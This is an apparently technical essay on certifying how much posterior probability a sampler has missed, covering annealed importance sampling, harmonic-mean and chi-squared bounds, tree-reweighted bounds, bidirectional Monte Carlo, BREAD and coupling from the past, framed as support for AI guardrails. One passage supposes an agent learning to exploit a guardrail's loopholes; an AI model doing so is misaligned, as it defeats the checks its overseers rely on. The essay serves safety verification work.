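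Computing Z exactly may be harder still. Exact counting problems of this kind form the class #P, and nobody knows whether computers can solve them in polynomial time. In November 2026, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of a related statement. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that it concerns the permanent, a sum of n! products of entries from an n × n table. The proof shows that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a polynomial number of operations. Z is also a sum of a huge number of simple products, but an ordinary program can do more than add and multiply, so the result doesn't settle whether a fast exact method exists.

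### Do worst cases matter?

Many statisticians would reply that few real problems resemble a posterior with a hidden spike or a logical puzzle built to be hard, and they would often be right. If the posterior is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density curves downwards everywhere, it has no separate modes and no gaps like the one on the sphere. Standard samplers then mix quickly even in high dimensions. Bandeira and colleagues also discuss regression problems where the posterior is log-concave only near the truth. A chain that starts there can work well, and methods that make larger jumps may do better when started elsewhere.

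The hardness theorems also do not rule out a method that certifies some posteriors and gives no certificate for the rest. SAT solvers already work this way, proving many large industrial formulas unsatisfiable and running out of time on others.

But hard cases can arise without an adversary. On the sphere, for example, the prior is uniform and almost any random starting point leads to failure. A guardrail may also face something close to an adversary if the agent learns to exploit its loopholes, as Bengio and colleagues fear.

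The reply is therefore useful for a certificate only if the analyst can prove that the posterior is one of the easy ones. For continuous parameters, the analyst may be able to do this by deriving log-concavity or a bound on the slope from the posterior's formula. Programs and causal graphs have no slopes, so the proof has to use other structure in the scores. For example, if a graph's score is a sum of separate terms for each variable, a single calculation can rule out every graph that contains a badly scoring part.

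## Turning bounds on the evidence into a bound on the missed mass

A proof about the structure of the scores is useful because it can put a ceiling on Z, the one number in m = 1 − Z_S/Z that a sampler can't supply. Neither Z_S nor Z has to be exact. Let L be a number no larger than Z_S, the evidence inside the explored set, and let U be a number no smaller than Z. Then Z_S/Z is at least L/U, so

m ≤ 1 − L/U.

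In the patch example, the program adds up the products of A, B and C and gets L = 0.00098. If someone proves that Z is at most U = 0.00105, then m is at most 6.7%. If U equals Z exactly, at 0.001, the bound is 2%, which is the true value of m. If L and U can each fail with probability 1%, the certificate fails with probability at most 2%.

L has to bound the evidence inside S, which is easy to confuse with the total evidence Z. Even two close bounds on Z don't show how much of it lies in S. When S is a list of theories, L is a plain sum, but when S is a region of parameter values, Z_S is itself an integral, so L needs its own proof.

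### How close the two bounds must be

Evidence can span hundreds of orders of magnitude, so people work with its logarithm. If the gap between ln U and ln L is g nats, the certificate is m ≤ 1 − e^(−g).

| Gap in nats | U divided by L | Certified bound on m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 1.010 | 1.0% |
| 10^(−8) | 1.00000001 | 0.000001% |

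When the gap is small, the bound on m is approximately equal to the gap. Approving an action based on average harm, with a tolerance of 0.009, therefore requires a gap of about 0.009 nats. The cautious bounds have a tolerance of about 10^(−8), so they require a gap of about 10^(−8) nats.

Most work on estimating evidence has the much easier goal of deciding which of several models fits some data best. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, generated small datasets from three kinds of model and fitted all three kinds to each. The right model beat the wrong ones by between 5.7 and 69 nats. They therefore asked which methods had a typical error below 10 nats, and they regard an error of a few nats as insignificant. That is sensible for comparing models, but for missed mass a gap of 3 nats gives "m is at most 95%", which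 no guardrail can use. Before using an evidence estimator from this literature, it is worth checking its reported accuracy against the table.

### Stochastic lower bounds

Importance sampling produces an estimate of Z that is never negative and is correct on average, or "unbiased". Call it Ẑ. These two properties alone limit how often it can be far too high. If Ẑ exceeded 20 × Z more than 5% of the time, those occasions would by themselves push its average above Z. This is Markov's inequality, and in logarithms it reads

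probability that ln Ẑ > ln Z + b is less than e^(−b).

By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is never higher than the logarithm of the average. If Ẑ is equally likely to be 0.0005 or 0.0015, its average is 0.001, but its average logarithm is ln 0.00087, which is 0.14 nats below ln 0.001. An estimate of ln Z is called a stochastic lower bound if it is too low on average and is too high by more than b nats with probability below e^(−b).

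No comparable bound limits how often Ẑ is too low. For example, an estimate that is zero in 999 runs out of 1,000 and 1,000 × Z in the remaining one is also unbiased.

To turn a stochastic lower bound into an L that holds with 95% confidence, the analyst divides Ẑ by 20, which lowers the bound on the log evidence by ln 20, or about 3 nats. The resulting certificate is too weak to be useful, because even if Ẑ and U are both exact and the sampler has missed nothing, it is only m ≤ 95%. Lowering the bound by only 0.009 nats would mean accepting a failure probability of up to 99.1%.

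### Annealed importance sampling

Simple importance sampling fails when its proposals look nothing like the posterior, because hardly any draw lands where the evidence is. Neal (1998), in *Annealed Importance Sampling*, replaced the single leap from prior to posterior with many short steps. The intermediate distributions are proportional to prior × likelihood^β, where β rises from 0 (the prior) to 1 (the posterior). One run works like this:

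1. Draw a theory from the prior and give it a weight of 1.
2. Raise β slightly, and multiply the weight by the current theory's likelihood to the power of the increase in β.
3. Make one or more MCMC moves that leave the distribution for the new β unchanged.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until β reaches 1.

The estimate of Z is the average weight over many runs. With the patch theories and a single stop at β = 0.5, each step multiplies the weight by the square root of a likelihood. Three runs might go as follows.

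| Theory drawn from the prior | First factor | Theory after the move | Second factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.0316 | A | 0.0346 | 0.00110 |
| C | 0.0224 | A | 0.0346 | 0.00077 |
| A | 0.0346 | A | 0.0346 | 0.00120 |

The average is 0.00102, close to the true 0.001.

The estimate is unbiased however badly the chain mixes. At each stage, the average total weight on any theory equals its prior × likelihood^β. This is true at the start, when every weight is 1 and the draws come from the prior. Step 2 multiplies each theory's weight by the factor needed to keep it true for the new β. Step 3 moves weight between theories by a rule that leaves the new distribution unchanged. At β = 1, the average weight on each theory is its prior × likelihood, and these averages sum to Z.

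The same argument applies to Z_S, the evidence inside S. Setting the weight of every run that ends outside S to zero and averaging as before gives an unbiased estimate of Z_S. The logarithm of this estimate is a stochastic lower bound on ln Z_S, which is the bound needed for L.

Neal also tested the method on a six-dimensional target with two modes. One mode, centred on +1 in every dimension, held a third of the probability, and a narrower one, centred on −1, held the other two thirds. Out of 1,000 runs with 200 distributions each, only 27 ended in the narrower mode. Those 27 had very high weights, so the average weight was 0.000766 (standard error 0.000127), close to the true value of 0.000744. Doubling and quadrupling the number of distributions didn't increase the number of runs that ended in the narrower mode.

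With 100 runs instead of 1,000, the chance of never seeing the larger mode would have been 7%. Neal simulated this case by taking the first 100 runs that ended in the smaller mode. They gave an estimate of 0.000228 with a standard error of 0.000020, which is sound as a lower bound. An analyst who added three standard errors and used the result as U would get 0.000288. Since the smaller mode contains 0.000248, the analyst would wrongly certify that m ≤ 14%, when the sampler had missed 67%.

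Annealing was the most dependable method on the three models Grosse and colleagues tested. It got within 10 nats in 1.6 seconds, 38 seconds and 16.5 minutes, respectively, on datasets of only 50 points with 25 measurements each. Averaging 25 runs improved the estimates that were already within 10 nats but made little difference to the others. Grosse and colleagues concluded that, for the same total computation, a few long runs usually work better than many short ones.

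### What more runs can buy

Averaging unbiased estimates of the evidence Z doesn't reduce the 3-nat loss from Markov's inequality, because the average is just another unbiased estimate and must still be divided by 20. As the number of runs grows, the resulting bound converges to Z/20.

The lower bound can be tightened by multiplying N independent, unbiased estimates of Z, which gives an unbiased estimate of Z^N. Markov's inequality still loosens the bound on the logarithm of Z^N by 3 nats, but this loosens the bound on ln Z by only 3/N nats. Gogate, Bidyuk and Dechter (2012), in *Studies in Lower Bounding Probability of Evidence using the Markov Inequality*, use a stronger form that also lets the analyst stop at the most favourable point in the sequence of estimates. However, the bound depends on the average logarithm of the estimates, which by Jensen's inequality is at most ln Z in expectation.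 The resulting loss is small if each of the N estimates is itself an average over many runs.

In a test with one mode, Neal's weights had a variance of 1.12 times their squared mean. With similar weights, using 300 averages of 1,000 runs each, Markov's inequality would lower L by about 0.01 nats and Jensen's by about 0.0006. The bound holds whatever the variance is, so the analyst doesn't need to know it, but a high variance makes L too low to be useful.

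Upper bounds have no such trick, since an average comes out too low whenever the runs miss a rare, heavy weight. Ruling that out takes outside knowledge about the weights, and the most convenient kind is a proved cap W that no weight can exceed. The empirical Bernstein inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Z ≤ Ẑ + √(2V × ln(2/δ) / n) + 7W × ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where n is the number of draws and V is the variance observed among their weights. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses the same inequality, scaled to quantities between 0 and 1, because it exploits a low variance without needing to know it in advance. The last term covers heavy weights that the draws happened not to include.

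The earlier importance sampler proposes theory D once in a million draws. D's weight is 20, so W = 20. If the sampler proposes A, B and C in the right proportions and 1,000 draws all miss D, the observed variance is practically zero and Ẑ is 0.00098, but the last term alone is 0.17 at 95% confidence. The resulting certificate, m ≤ 99.4%, is true but too loose to be useful.

There is always some cap when the data are discrete, because a likelihood can't exceed 1 and neither can a weight in annealed importance sampling that starts from the prior. The trouble is the size of Z beside it. A formula that Gogate and colleagues quote puts the number of draws from the prior needed for a relative error of ε at

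4 × ln(2/δ) / (Z × ε²).

Estimating the total for the four patch theories with an error of 0.9% at 95% confidence takes about 180 million draws, even though they can be added up by hand. For Z below 10^(−20), Gogate and colleagues say that even a cruder estimate needs roughly 10^19 draws.

A proved limit on the variance can also take the place of a cap. *Estimating Normalizing Constants for Log-Concave Distributions* (2019) contains a lemma for methods that, like annealing, estimate Z as a product of M ratios. If the variance of each estimated ratio is at most ε²/(40M) times its square, random error moves the product by more than ε nats with probability at most 1/8. (The lemma makes separate allowances for bias and for the starting value.) With 100 ratios and ε = 0.01, each ratio needs a relative variance of 2.5 × 10^(−8). If a single draw has a relative variance of 1, that takes 40 million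 independent draws per ratio. This is a lot of computation but possible, provided someone can prove the variance limit. The observed variance can't replace a proved limit, because in Neal's 100 runs it was low only because none of them had found the larger mode.

### The harmonic mean estimator

The cheapest candidate for U uses only the posterior samples that an analyst already has. Averaged over the posterior, one divided by the likelihood is

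sum of (prior × likelihood / Z) × (1 / likelihood) = (sum of priors) / Z = 1/Z.

The analyst averages 1/likelihood over the samples and inverts the average to get the harmonic mean of the likelihoods. With exact posterior samples, the average is an unbiased estimate of 1/Z, so by Markov's and Jensen's inequalities, the log of the harmonic mean is a stochastic upper bound on ln Z.

Samples from a chain that has missed a mode are not exact. If the chain samples S perfectly and never leaves it, the same calculation gives Z_S divided by the total prior probability of S. Put that in place of U and the evidence cancels:

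1 − L/U = 1 − (prior probability of S).

The "certificate" is the prior probability of everything the sampler missed, so it ignores the data. For a sampler that misses D, it is 4%, which is above the true m of 2%. For one that finds B, C and D but misses A, it is 50%, which is below the true m of 60%. A narrow mode with a prior probability of one in a million could hold 98% of the posterior, and if the sampler missed it, the certificate would be only one in a million.

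The harmonic mean estimator can be badly wrong even with exact posterior samples. Theories that fit the data very badly have enormous values of 1/likelihood, and the identity depends on them, but posterior samples almost never include them. If half the prior lies on such theories, a realistic sample leaves out half of the sum, and the estimate of Z is twice the true value. In high dimensions, nearly all of the prior can lie on them. Grosse and colleagues found that the harmonic mean vastly overestimated the evidence on their clustering model, with nearly the same error after a hundred times as much computing. Neal called it the "worst Monte Carlo method ever" in the title of a 2008 blog post. Reverse annealing fixes this problem, but it still has to start from an exact posterior sample.

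### Bounds based on the chi-squared divergence

Variational methods turn the estimation of Z into an optimisation problem. They take a formula that bounds Z for every distribution q in some family and search for the q that makes the bound tightest. A well-known upper bound of this kind uses the importance weights w = prior × likelihood / (probability under q). Their average is Z, and the average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so

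Z ≤ √(average of w² over q).

The excess depends on the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far q is from the posterior. The bound is exact if q equals the posterior, and infinite if q gives zero probability to a theory with positive posterior probability. *Variational Inference via χ Upper Bound Minimization* (Dieng, Tran and colleagues, 2016) proposed the bound for Bayesian models. *Neural Variational Inference and Learning in Undirected Graphical Models* (Kuleshov and Ermon, 2017) used the same inequality for networks of interacting variables.

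The formula itself accounts for missing modes. If q is the sampler that rarely proposes D, D's weight contributes 400/1,000,000 to the average of w², so U is 0.02 and m is at most 95%. Dieng and colleagues prove that using a power lower than 2, and taking the corresponding root, gives a tighter bound. With a power of 1.1, U falls to 0.00103 and the bound on m falls to about 5%, not far above the true 2%.

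But computing that average exactly requires visiting every theory, so in practice it has to be estimated from samples. A thousand draws from q will almost certainly miss D, which gives U = 0.00098 and a certificate of m = 0. Dieng and colleagues acknowledge that the sampled version isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound. Taking the root or logarithm of a sample average biases the estimate downward, which preserves a lower bound but can invalidate an upper one. They avoid this during training by minimising the average of w² directly, although this has high variance. On simulated data with known evidence, the gap between their upper and lower bounds became small after a few iterations. Kuleshov and Ermon warn that on sharply peaked targets with several modes, the sampled estimates tend to fall below the true Z when q starts far from the target, which is the case that matters for missed mass.

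Ivanov, Kholkin and colleagues (2026), in *TUBE*, remove the pull of the logarithm. For any positive guess ψ at the evidence,

ln Z ≤ ln ψ + (Z − ψ)/ψ,

because the logarithm's curve lies below each of its tangents. The right-hand side is a straight line in Z, so an unbiased estimate of Z gives an unbiased estimate of the bound. If ψ itself comes from samples, they must be independent of the ones used for Z.

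They tested the tangent bound on language models that fill in the words of a text in random order, where the probability of a text is an average over all possible orders. With blocks of four tokens there are only 24 orders per block, so they could compute the exact answer. They report perplexity, which falls as the probability of the text rises, so a valid upper bound on the evidence must give a perplexity no higher than the exact value of 18.46. Two rival estimators gave 18.55 and 18.76, which are too high. The sampled chi-squared bound gave 17.50, which is below the exact value, though nothing guaranteed that it would be. The tangent bound gave 17.74. Its gap of 0.04 nats per token is small enough to show that these models assign real text a lower probability than a comparable model that writes from left to right, but it adds up to 40 nats over a text of 1,000 tokens.

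The tangent bound is above ln Z on average, which is a weaker guarantee than being above it with a stated probability. With ψ = 0.00098 and the same sampler, 999 of every 1,000 runs, each of 1,000 draws, give a gap of zero. The other run includes D and gives a gap of about 20 nats. The average gap is 0.0204 nats, just above the required 0.0202, so Ivanov and colleagues are right about the expectation. But an analyst who makes only one run will almost certainly conclude that nothing is missing.

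### Tree-reweighted bounds

Upper bounds that involve no sampling exist for some posteriors. They apply when a theory is a list of settings and its prior × likelihood is a product of factors that each involve only one or two settings. For example, a theory might specify which components of a server network are faulty, with a factor for each component and for each connected pair.

If the connections form a tree, with no loops, a program can compute Z exactly by starting at the ends and summing out one component at a time. Loops prevent this. The tree-reweighted method covers the network with several trees, gives each tree T a share ρ_T of the total, and divides the factors among them so that the weighted geometric mean of the tree products equals the original product for every theory. Then

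ln Z ≤ sum over trees of ρ_T × ln Z_T,

where Z_T is the exactly computed total for tree T.

For example, three components might be connected in a triangle, with each pair contributing a factor of 2 if both are in the same state and 1 otherwise. Of the eight theories, two have a product of 8 and six have a product of 2, so Z is 28. Removing one connection at a time leaves three trees, each with a share of one third. Every connection is missing from one of the three trees, so to compensate, its factor of 2 must become 2^1.5, or 2.83, in the other two. Each tree then has a total of 29.3, so U is also 29.3.

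That bound holds with certainty and assumes nothing about what a sampler has visited. But it is 0.046 nats too high, so even when the sampler has found every theory, the certificate is m ≤ 4.5%. For a network of ten separate triangles, the gap is ten times as large, 0.46 nats, and the certificate weakens to m ≤ 37%.

The results are worse on realistic problems. In *Probabilistic Variational Bounds for Graphical Models*, Liu, Fisher and Ihler describe the gap between such upper bounds and standard lower bounds as often too large to be useful. They also used weighted mini-buckets, a relative of the tree method that allows larger factors and gives tighter bounds but uses more memory. On one benchmark problem, the mini-bucket bounds were too high by 6.3 nats at a low memory setting and 2.4 nats at a higher one. These correspond to upper bounds of 99.8% and 91% on the missed mass.

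Their main contribution was to combine these bounds with sampling. They draw theories from the weighted average of the tree distributions. For every theory, the product is U times the geometric mean of its tree probabilities, and the probability of drawing it is their arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean, so the importance weight can't exceed U. In the triangle, every weight is either 26.4 or 29.3.

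This supplies the proved cap that the Bernstein inequality needs, so the loose but certain bound can be used to get a much tighter one with a small failure probability. In the triangle, about 1,700 draws typically bring U to within 0.9% of Z at 95% confidence. On two larger benchmark networks, Liu and colleagues obtained tight intervals with 10,000 to 100,000 draws, where a method whose number of draws grows with 1/Z would have needed about 10^25 and 10^17. Harder cases needed more draws. On a 10 × 10 grid with connections of moderate strength, 10,000 draws gave no meaningful lower bound, and the interval became tight on both sides only with around ten million.

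For the strictest tolerances, the cap allows a more direct route than comparing an estimate of Z with Z_S. If no weight exceeds W, the sampler must propose theories outside S with probability at least m × Z/W. If n new draws all fall inside S, then with 95% confidence

m ≤ 3W / (n × Z_S).

This is the earlier test with fresh posterior draws, except that it needs W/Z_S times as many draws and they need not be exact. When W is 2.4 nats above Z_S, a factor of 11, it takes about 3,700 draws to certify a bound of 0.009 and 3.3 billion to certify 10^(−8). In practice, some draws will fall outside S because the tree mixture spreads its proposals widely. The analyst can then bound the evidence outside S by applying the Bernstein inequality to the weights of those draws alone.

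Lou, Dechter and Ihler (2017) ran a search alongside the sampling. The search keeps refining the distribution that the draws come from, so an analyst can stop at any time with a valid bound, or continue if it isn't tight enough.

These methods require a score that splits into small factors. When theories are programs, changing one character can change the likelihood of every observation, so there are no small factors to arrange into trees. The only cap left is the largest possible likelihood, and using it makes the number of draws grow in proportion to 1/Z again.

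## Bidirectional Monte Carlo and the need for an exact posterior sample

An exact posterior sample can give an upper bound on Z even when nobody can prove a useful cap on the weights. In 2015, Grosse and colleagues used this to build bidirectional Monte Carlo, which anneals from the prior to the posterior for a lower bound and from the posterior to the prior for an upper bound. It works well on simulated data, where an exact sample is readily available, but real data rarely come with one. A single exact sample will also usually miss a mode that holds 2% of the posterior.

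### Simulated data come with one exact sample

Suppose we draw a theory from the prior and then simulate a record of server failures from it. The probability of getting a particular theory and record is prior × likelihood, which equals Z × posterior. This procedure therefore gives each pair the same probability as choosing the record first and then drawing a theory from the exact posterior given that record.

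In a million such simulations with the four patch theories, about 1,000 would reproduce the company's record. Of those, about 600 would come from A, 300 from B, 80 from C and 20 from D, which are the posterior proportions. So anyone who simulates a dataset and remembers which theory produced it has an exact posterior sample for that dataset, without knowing Z.

Each dataset comes with only one exact posterior sample, the theory that generated it. A Markov chain started from that sample produces more draws, but they depend on it, and a chain that starts at A may never reach D.

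### Annealing from the posterior back to the prior

The harmonic mean estimator goes from the posterior to the prior in a single step, which usually makes its upper bound far too high. Reverse annealing instead starts at the exact sample with β = 1 and lowers β in many small steps. At each step, it divides the weight by the current theory's likelihood raised to the power of the decrease in β.

With one stop at β = 0.5, a reverse run might start at A, divide its weight by 0.0346, move to B and divide by 0.0316. The final weight is 913, and its inverse, 0.00110, is the estimate of Z. An earlier forward run followed the same path in the opposite direction and gave the same estimate.

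The average reverse weight is exactly 1/Z, by the same argument that makes forward annealing unbiased, so the inverse of a sampled reverse weight is a stochastic upper bound on the evidence Z. This holds only if the starting theory is an exact sample from the posterior. If it comes from an approximate sampler, the result may be too low, with no limit on how often this happens.

If every move mixes perfectly, the two bounds close quickly. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka, in *Measuring the non-asymptotic convergence of sequential Monte Carlo samplers using probabilistic programming*, note that the gap is then a sum of divergences between neighbouring distributions. For T equal steps in β, the average gap simplifies to

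(average log-likelihood under the posterior − average log-likelihood under the prior) / T.

For the patch theories, the difference in brackets is 0.087 nats. Two steps give an average gap of 0.044 nats, and ten bring it just below the 0.009 that the company needs. If the difference were 10,000 nats, reaching 0.009 would take about 1.1 million steps, which is often feasible. The formula no longer holds when the chain can't move between modes.

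### Three models with known evidence

Grosse and colleagues tested the method on three models of small data tables. The first sorts data points into clusters, the second approximates the table by a product of two smaller ones, and the third describes each point by a list of yes-or-no attributes. For each simulated dataset, the longest forward and reverse runs gave estimates of the log evidence within 1 nat of each other. They treated the midpoint as the true value and measured other methods against it.

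Three methods came within 10 nats on at least one model: annealing, sequential Monte Carlo, and nested sampling. Sequential Monte Carlo adds the observations one at a time, and nested sampling gradually raises the minimum likelihood a theory must have.

| Model | Annealing | Sequential Monte Carlo | Nested sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 7.0 nats in 38 seconds | 4.6 nats in 10 seconds | 5.7 nats in 51 seconds |
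| Product of two tables | 8.6 nats in 1.6 seconds | above 10 nats | above 10 nats |
| Yes-or-no attributes | 7.5 nats in 16.5 minutes | 4.7 nats in 69 minutes | 9.0 nats in 15 minutes |

Comparison with a trusted value exposed errors that would otherwise have been hard to see. One estimator was more than 1,000 nats too low on the second model. Nested sampling overestimated the evidence too often to count as a stochastic lower bound. On the clustering model, a variational method was 15 nats too low even when started from the values that generated the data, so the error came from its approximation rather than a poor search. Grosse and colleagues also report Iain Murray's observation that very different algorithms can give confident, closely matching estimates that are far from the truth.

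However, agreement to within 1 nat supports only the claim that the missed mass m is at most 63%. All of this also concerns simulated data. Grosse and colleagues wrote that they knew of no way to get accurate upper bounds on the evidence for real data.

### BREAD: what the gap measures

In 2016, Grosse and colleagues turned the method into BREAD ("Bounding Divergences with Reverse Annealing"), a test of samplers. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. KL(p‖q) is the average of ln(p/q) over draws from p, and it is large when q gives very little probability to something that p produces often. The Jeffreys divergence, KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p), is large if the sampler misses probable theories or produces improbable ones.

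The proof treats the whole path of an annealing run as one object. Let F be the probability of a path in the forward direction and R its probability in the reverse direction, starting from an exact posterior sample. The forward estimate of the evidence from one path is Z × R/F. Averaging its logarithm over forward paths gives

ln Z − KL(F‖R).

The reverse run gives the same expression, Z × R/F, but the average is over reverse paths, so it comes to

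ln Z + KL(R‖F).

The difference between the two is KL(F‖R) + KL(R‖F), the Jeffreys divergence between the two kinds of path. Keeping only the final theory of each path can't increase this divergence, so the average gap is at least the Jeffreys divergence between the sampler's output and the posterior.

If a sampler never leaves S, its KL divergence to the posterior is at least −ln(1 − m), where m is the missed mass. A proved upper bound of 0.009 nats on the Jeffreys divergence would therefore certify that m is below 0.009.

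To see how loose the bound is, Grosse and colleagues used three grids of 7 × 7 cells, where a program can calculate both quantities exactly. The sampler moved one cell at a time. On two grids, each cell's log probability came from a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 2 for the easy grid and 10 for the hard one. The third grid had four quadrants separated by very improbable cells, with 87% of the probability in one quadrant.

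| Grid | Divergence with 100 distributions | Divergence with 1,000 distributions | Average gap with 1,000 distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.13 | 0.005 | 0.071 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 1.84 | 2.31 |
| Barrier | 1.65 | 1.09 | 1.18 |

On the two difficult grids, the bound is 26% and 9% too high, which is tight for a comparison of whole paths. On the easy grid, it is too high by a factor of almost 14 but still small enough to show that the sampler works well. However, these figures are exact averages over all possible runs, and an analyst sees only a few.

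### When both bounds miss the same 2%

Theory D has a prior of 4%, so one forward run in 25 would start there. A dangerous mode would more likely be narrow, with little prior probability and a high likelihood. Suppose instead that D's prior is 0.0001 and its likelihood is 0.2. Their product is still 0.00002, and D's posterior is still 2%. The rest of D's original prior probability goes to theories that fit the data very badly. Chains move freely among all the other theories but never into or out of D.

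With probability 99%, all of a hundred forward runs start outside D. If they do, and the steps are fine enough, their estimate of the evidence is 0.00098. The estimate from the reverse run depends on where the exact posterior sample falls.

| Exact sample | Probability | Forward estimate | Reverse estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside D | 98% | 0.00098 | 0.00098 | practically 0 |
| In D | 2% | 0.00098 | 0.2 | 5.3 nats |

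In 98 cases out of 100, the two bounds nearly agree on a value that is 98% of the true evidence. An analyst who trusted the bounds would certify that m is about 0.0001, which is D's prior, when it is 0.02. More annealing steps would bring the bounds closer together without correcting this error.

These results are consistent with the theorems. The average gap is 0.106 nats, which matches the Jeffreys divergence, but almost all of it comes from the 2% of cases in which the sample lies in D. Markov's inequality also allows a stochastic upper bound to be too low by 0.02 nats with probability up to e^(−0.02), or 98%. This is exactly the failure that occurs here, so no sharper analysis of the same estimate could rule it out.

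If the sample falls in D, this one exact draw reveals a mode that the forward runs might never have found, and the gap of 5.3 nats is easy to notice.

More exact samples make such a discovery likelier. If there are K independent ones, all of them miss D with probability 0.98^K.

| Exact samples | Probability that all miss D |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 149 | 5% |
| 228 | 1% |

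The analyst should look at each reverse run separately. Averaging 50 reverse weights, one of them from D, correctly gives an estimate of Z very close to 0.001, but it hides the one run that revealed the problem.

The analyst must add 3 nats to the reverse estimate to turn it into a bound with 95% confidence. Multiplying N independent estimates reduces this margin to 3/N nats, as it does for lower bounds, but each estimate needs its own exact sample. A margin of 0.009 nats therefore takes about 333 exact samples. Checking whether fresh exact draws fall inside S is much simpler and needs 332 draws for the same tolerance, so reverse annealing saves no exact samples if the analyst can check membership of S. It is more useful for measuring how well annealing works when the chains do mix.

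### The protocol for real data

BREAD tries to carry results from simulated data over to a real dataset. It treats a model's hyperparameters, general settings such as the level of noise, separately from its other unknowns. The analyst:

1. runs ordinary approximate inference on the real data to estimate the hyperparameters;
2. simulates a new dataset with those hyperparameters;
3. runs annealing in both directions on the simulated data, and in the forward direction on the real data;
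4. checks that the forward estimates rise and level off in a similar way on both.

Analysts often give hyperparameters very broad priors, and datasets drawn from such priors can look nothing like the real one. Fixing the hyperparameters avoids this mismatch, but the fixed values are not a draw from their posterior, so the reverse run no longer starts from an exact posterior sample. Grosse and colleagues run some MCMC steps from this starting point before annealing and expect the result to be close enough, unless the prior puts most of its probability far from the estimated values.

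They tested this on a regression model with broad priors, using between 10 and 10,000 of these extra steps, and the upper bounds were indistinguishable. They also compared a health dataset with simulated data, and the forward estimates levelled off at about the same rate. They knew of no rigorous way to make this comparison and said they would prefer a stronger one.

The check can easily pass when the sampler has missed a mode. Suppose the posterior for the real data has a narrow mode like D and the posterior for the simulated data doesn't. Forward runs that never reach D level off smoothly in both cases, but on the real data they level off 0.02 nats too low. Comparing the final levels doesn't reveal the error, because the true log evidence differs between the datasets. The first step also relies on the kind of inference that the protocol is meant to judge.

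BREAD has proved useful to developers. In tests of WebPPL, a language for writing probabilistic models, the reverse estimates were well below the forward ones, which should almost never happen. This led Grosse and colleagues to a bug in how WebPPL drew from a multivariate normal distribution. They also found that summing out one group of variables made WebPPL converge much faster on a table-factoring model, but in Stan, a widely used statistics package, the same change took more time than it saved.

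### Subjective divergence: a trusted reference in place of an exact sample

Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka (2016), in *Quantifying the probable approximation error of probabilistic inference programs*, take a different route to real data. They replace the exact sample with draws from a "reference" program that the analyst trusts, for example a much slower sampler. For each draw, let w be prior × likelihood divided by the probability that the sampler under test produces it. The subjective divergence is

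(average of ln w over the reference's draws) − (average of ln w over the sampler's own draws).

Z shifts both averages equally, so it cancels. If the sampler's output probabilities are too hard to calculate, another program, such as reverse annealing, estimates them by guessing which internal random choices led to each output. For ordinary MCMC, which doesn't pass through intermediate distributions, the guesses are so poor that the resulting bound is trivial.

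With an exact reference, the subjective divergence is at least the Jeffreys divergence, as in BREAD. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka prove weaker results for approximate references, which depend on the reference's quality. For example, the subjective divergence is still at least the KL divergence from the sampler to the posterior if the reference is at least as close to the posterior as it is to the sampler.

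In the BREAD paper, Grosse and colleagues object that checking such a condition may require the very divergences that nobody can compute. Without that condition, they regard the measure as a heuristic and point out that it can be negative. Their example has two theories with posteriors of 90% and 10%. The sampler produces each half the time, while a bad reference produces the first 10% of the time and the second 90%. With Z left out, ln w is 0.588 for the first theory and −1.609 for the second. The average is −1.390 over the reference and −0.511 over the sampler, so the subjective divergence is −0.879, while the true Jeffreys divergence is +0.879.

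For missed mass, an estimate near zero is more worrying than a negative one, which at least shows that something is wrong. Consider again the sampler that is right about A, B and C but produces D only once in 10^12 draws, and suppose that the reference underrepresents D to the same degree. The weights the analyst sees are all equal, so the estimated divergence is zero, but the true Jeffreys divergence is 0.47 nats. The condition above fails here because the reference is closer to the sampler than to the posterior.

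Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka (2017), in *AIDE*, extended the idea to a wider range of samplers. On a posterior with two modes, the sampler's own estimates of the evidence suggested that it had nearly converged, but their method detected that it had missed a mode, because the reference covered both. On a model of a hidden sequence of states, a very good approximate reference gave nearly the same results as an exact one. But they call ensuring an accurate reference "an intrinsically hard problem", and expect people to rely on a mixture of subjective assumptions and testing.

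### Exact samples for real data

Coupling from the past, which Propp and Wilson published in 1996, produces exact samples from some posteriors without simulating the data. If a chain had been running forever, its present position would be an exact posterior sample, and the algorithm finds that position in finite time. It starts a copy of the chain from every possible theory, T steps in the past, and moves all the copies with the same random numbers. If they have all met by the present, the endless chain must be at the same position, wherever it was T steps ago. If they haven't, the algorithm goes back twice as far and reuses the random numbers for the steps it has already simulated.

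Suppose a chain always moves from state 1 to state 2, and moves from state 2 to either state with equal probability. In the long run, it spends two thirds of its time in state 2. Two copies of the chain start in different states and share a coin flip at each step. Heads sends both to state 2, and tails makes them swap places. The copies always meet in state 2, so a program that reported their first meeting place would never return state 1. Starting the copies far enough in the past that they have met by a fixed present time, and reporting their state at that time, gives state 2 with probability exactly two thirds.

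Running a copy of the sampler from every theory is usually impossible, but some models have an order that makes it unnecessary. The standard example is the Ising model of a magnet, in which each site points up or down and neighbouring sites tend to point the same way. With suitable moves, if every site that is up in one copy is also up in another, this remains true as both copies run. Two copies are therefore enough, one starting with every site up and the other with every site down. When these two reach the same state, copies started from any other state would have reached it too. Grosse and colleagues mention that bidirectional Monte Carlo could use exact samples obtained this way, without simulated data.

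A model of faults in a server network could have the same order if each fault made its neighbours more likely to fail. But rival explanations usually make each other less probable. For example, evidence that faulty hardware caused an outage makes an overload a less probable cause. This breaks the simple order, and programs and causal graphs have no obvious order.

If there is a barrier around D, the copies take about as long to meet as a chain takes to cross it. The algorithm then fails safely by not finishing, but an analyst who discards slow runs loses the guarantee. In the example with two states, keeping only the runs that finish after one step would leave only samples of state 2.

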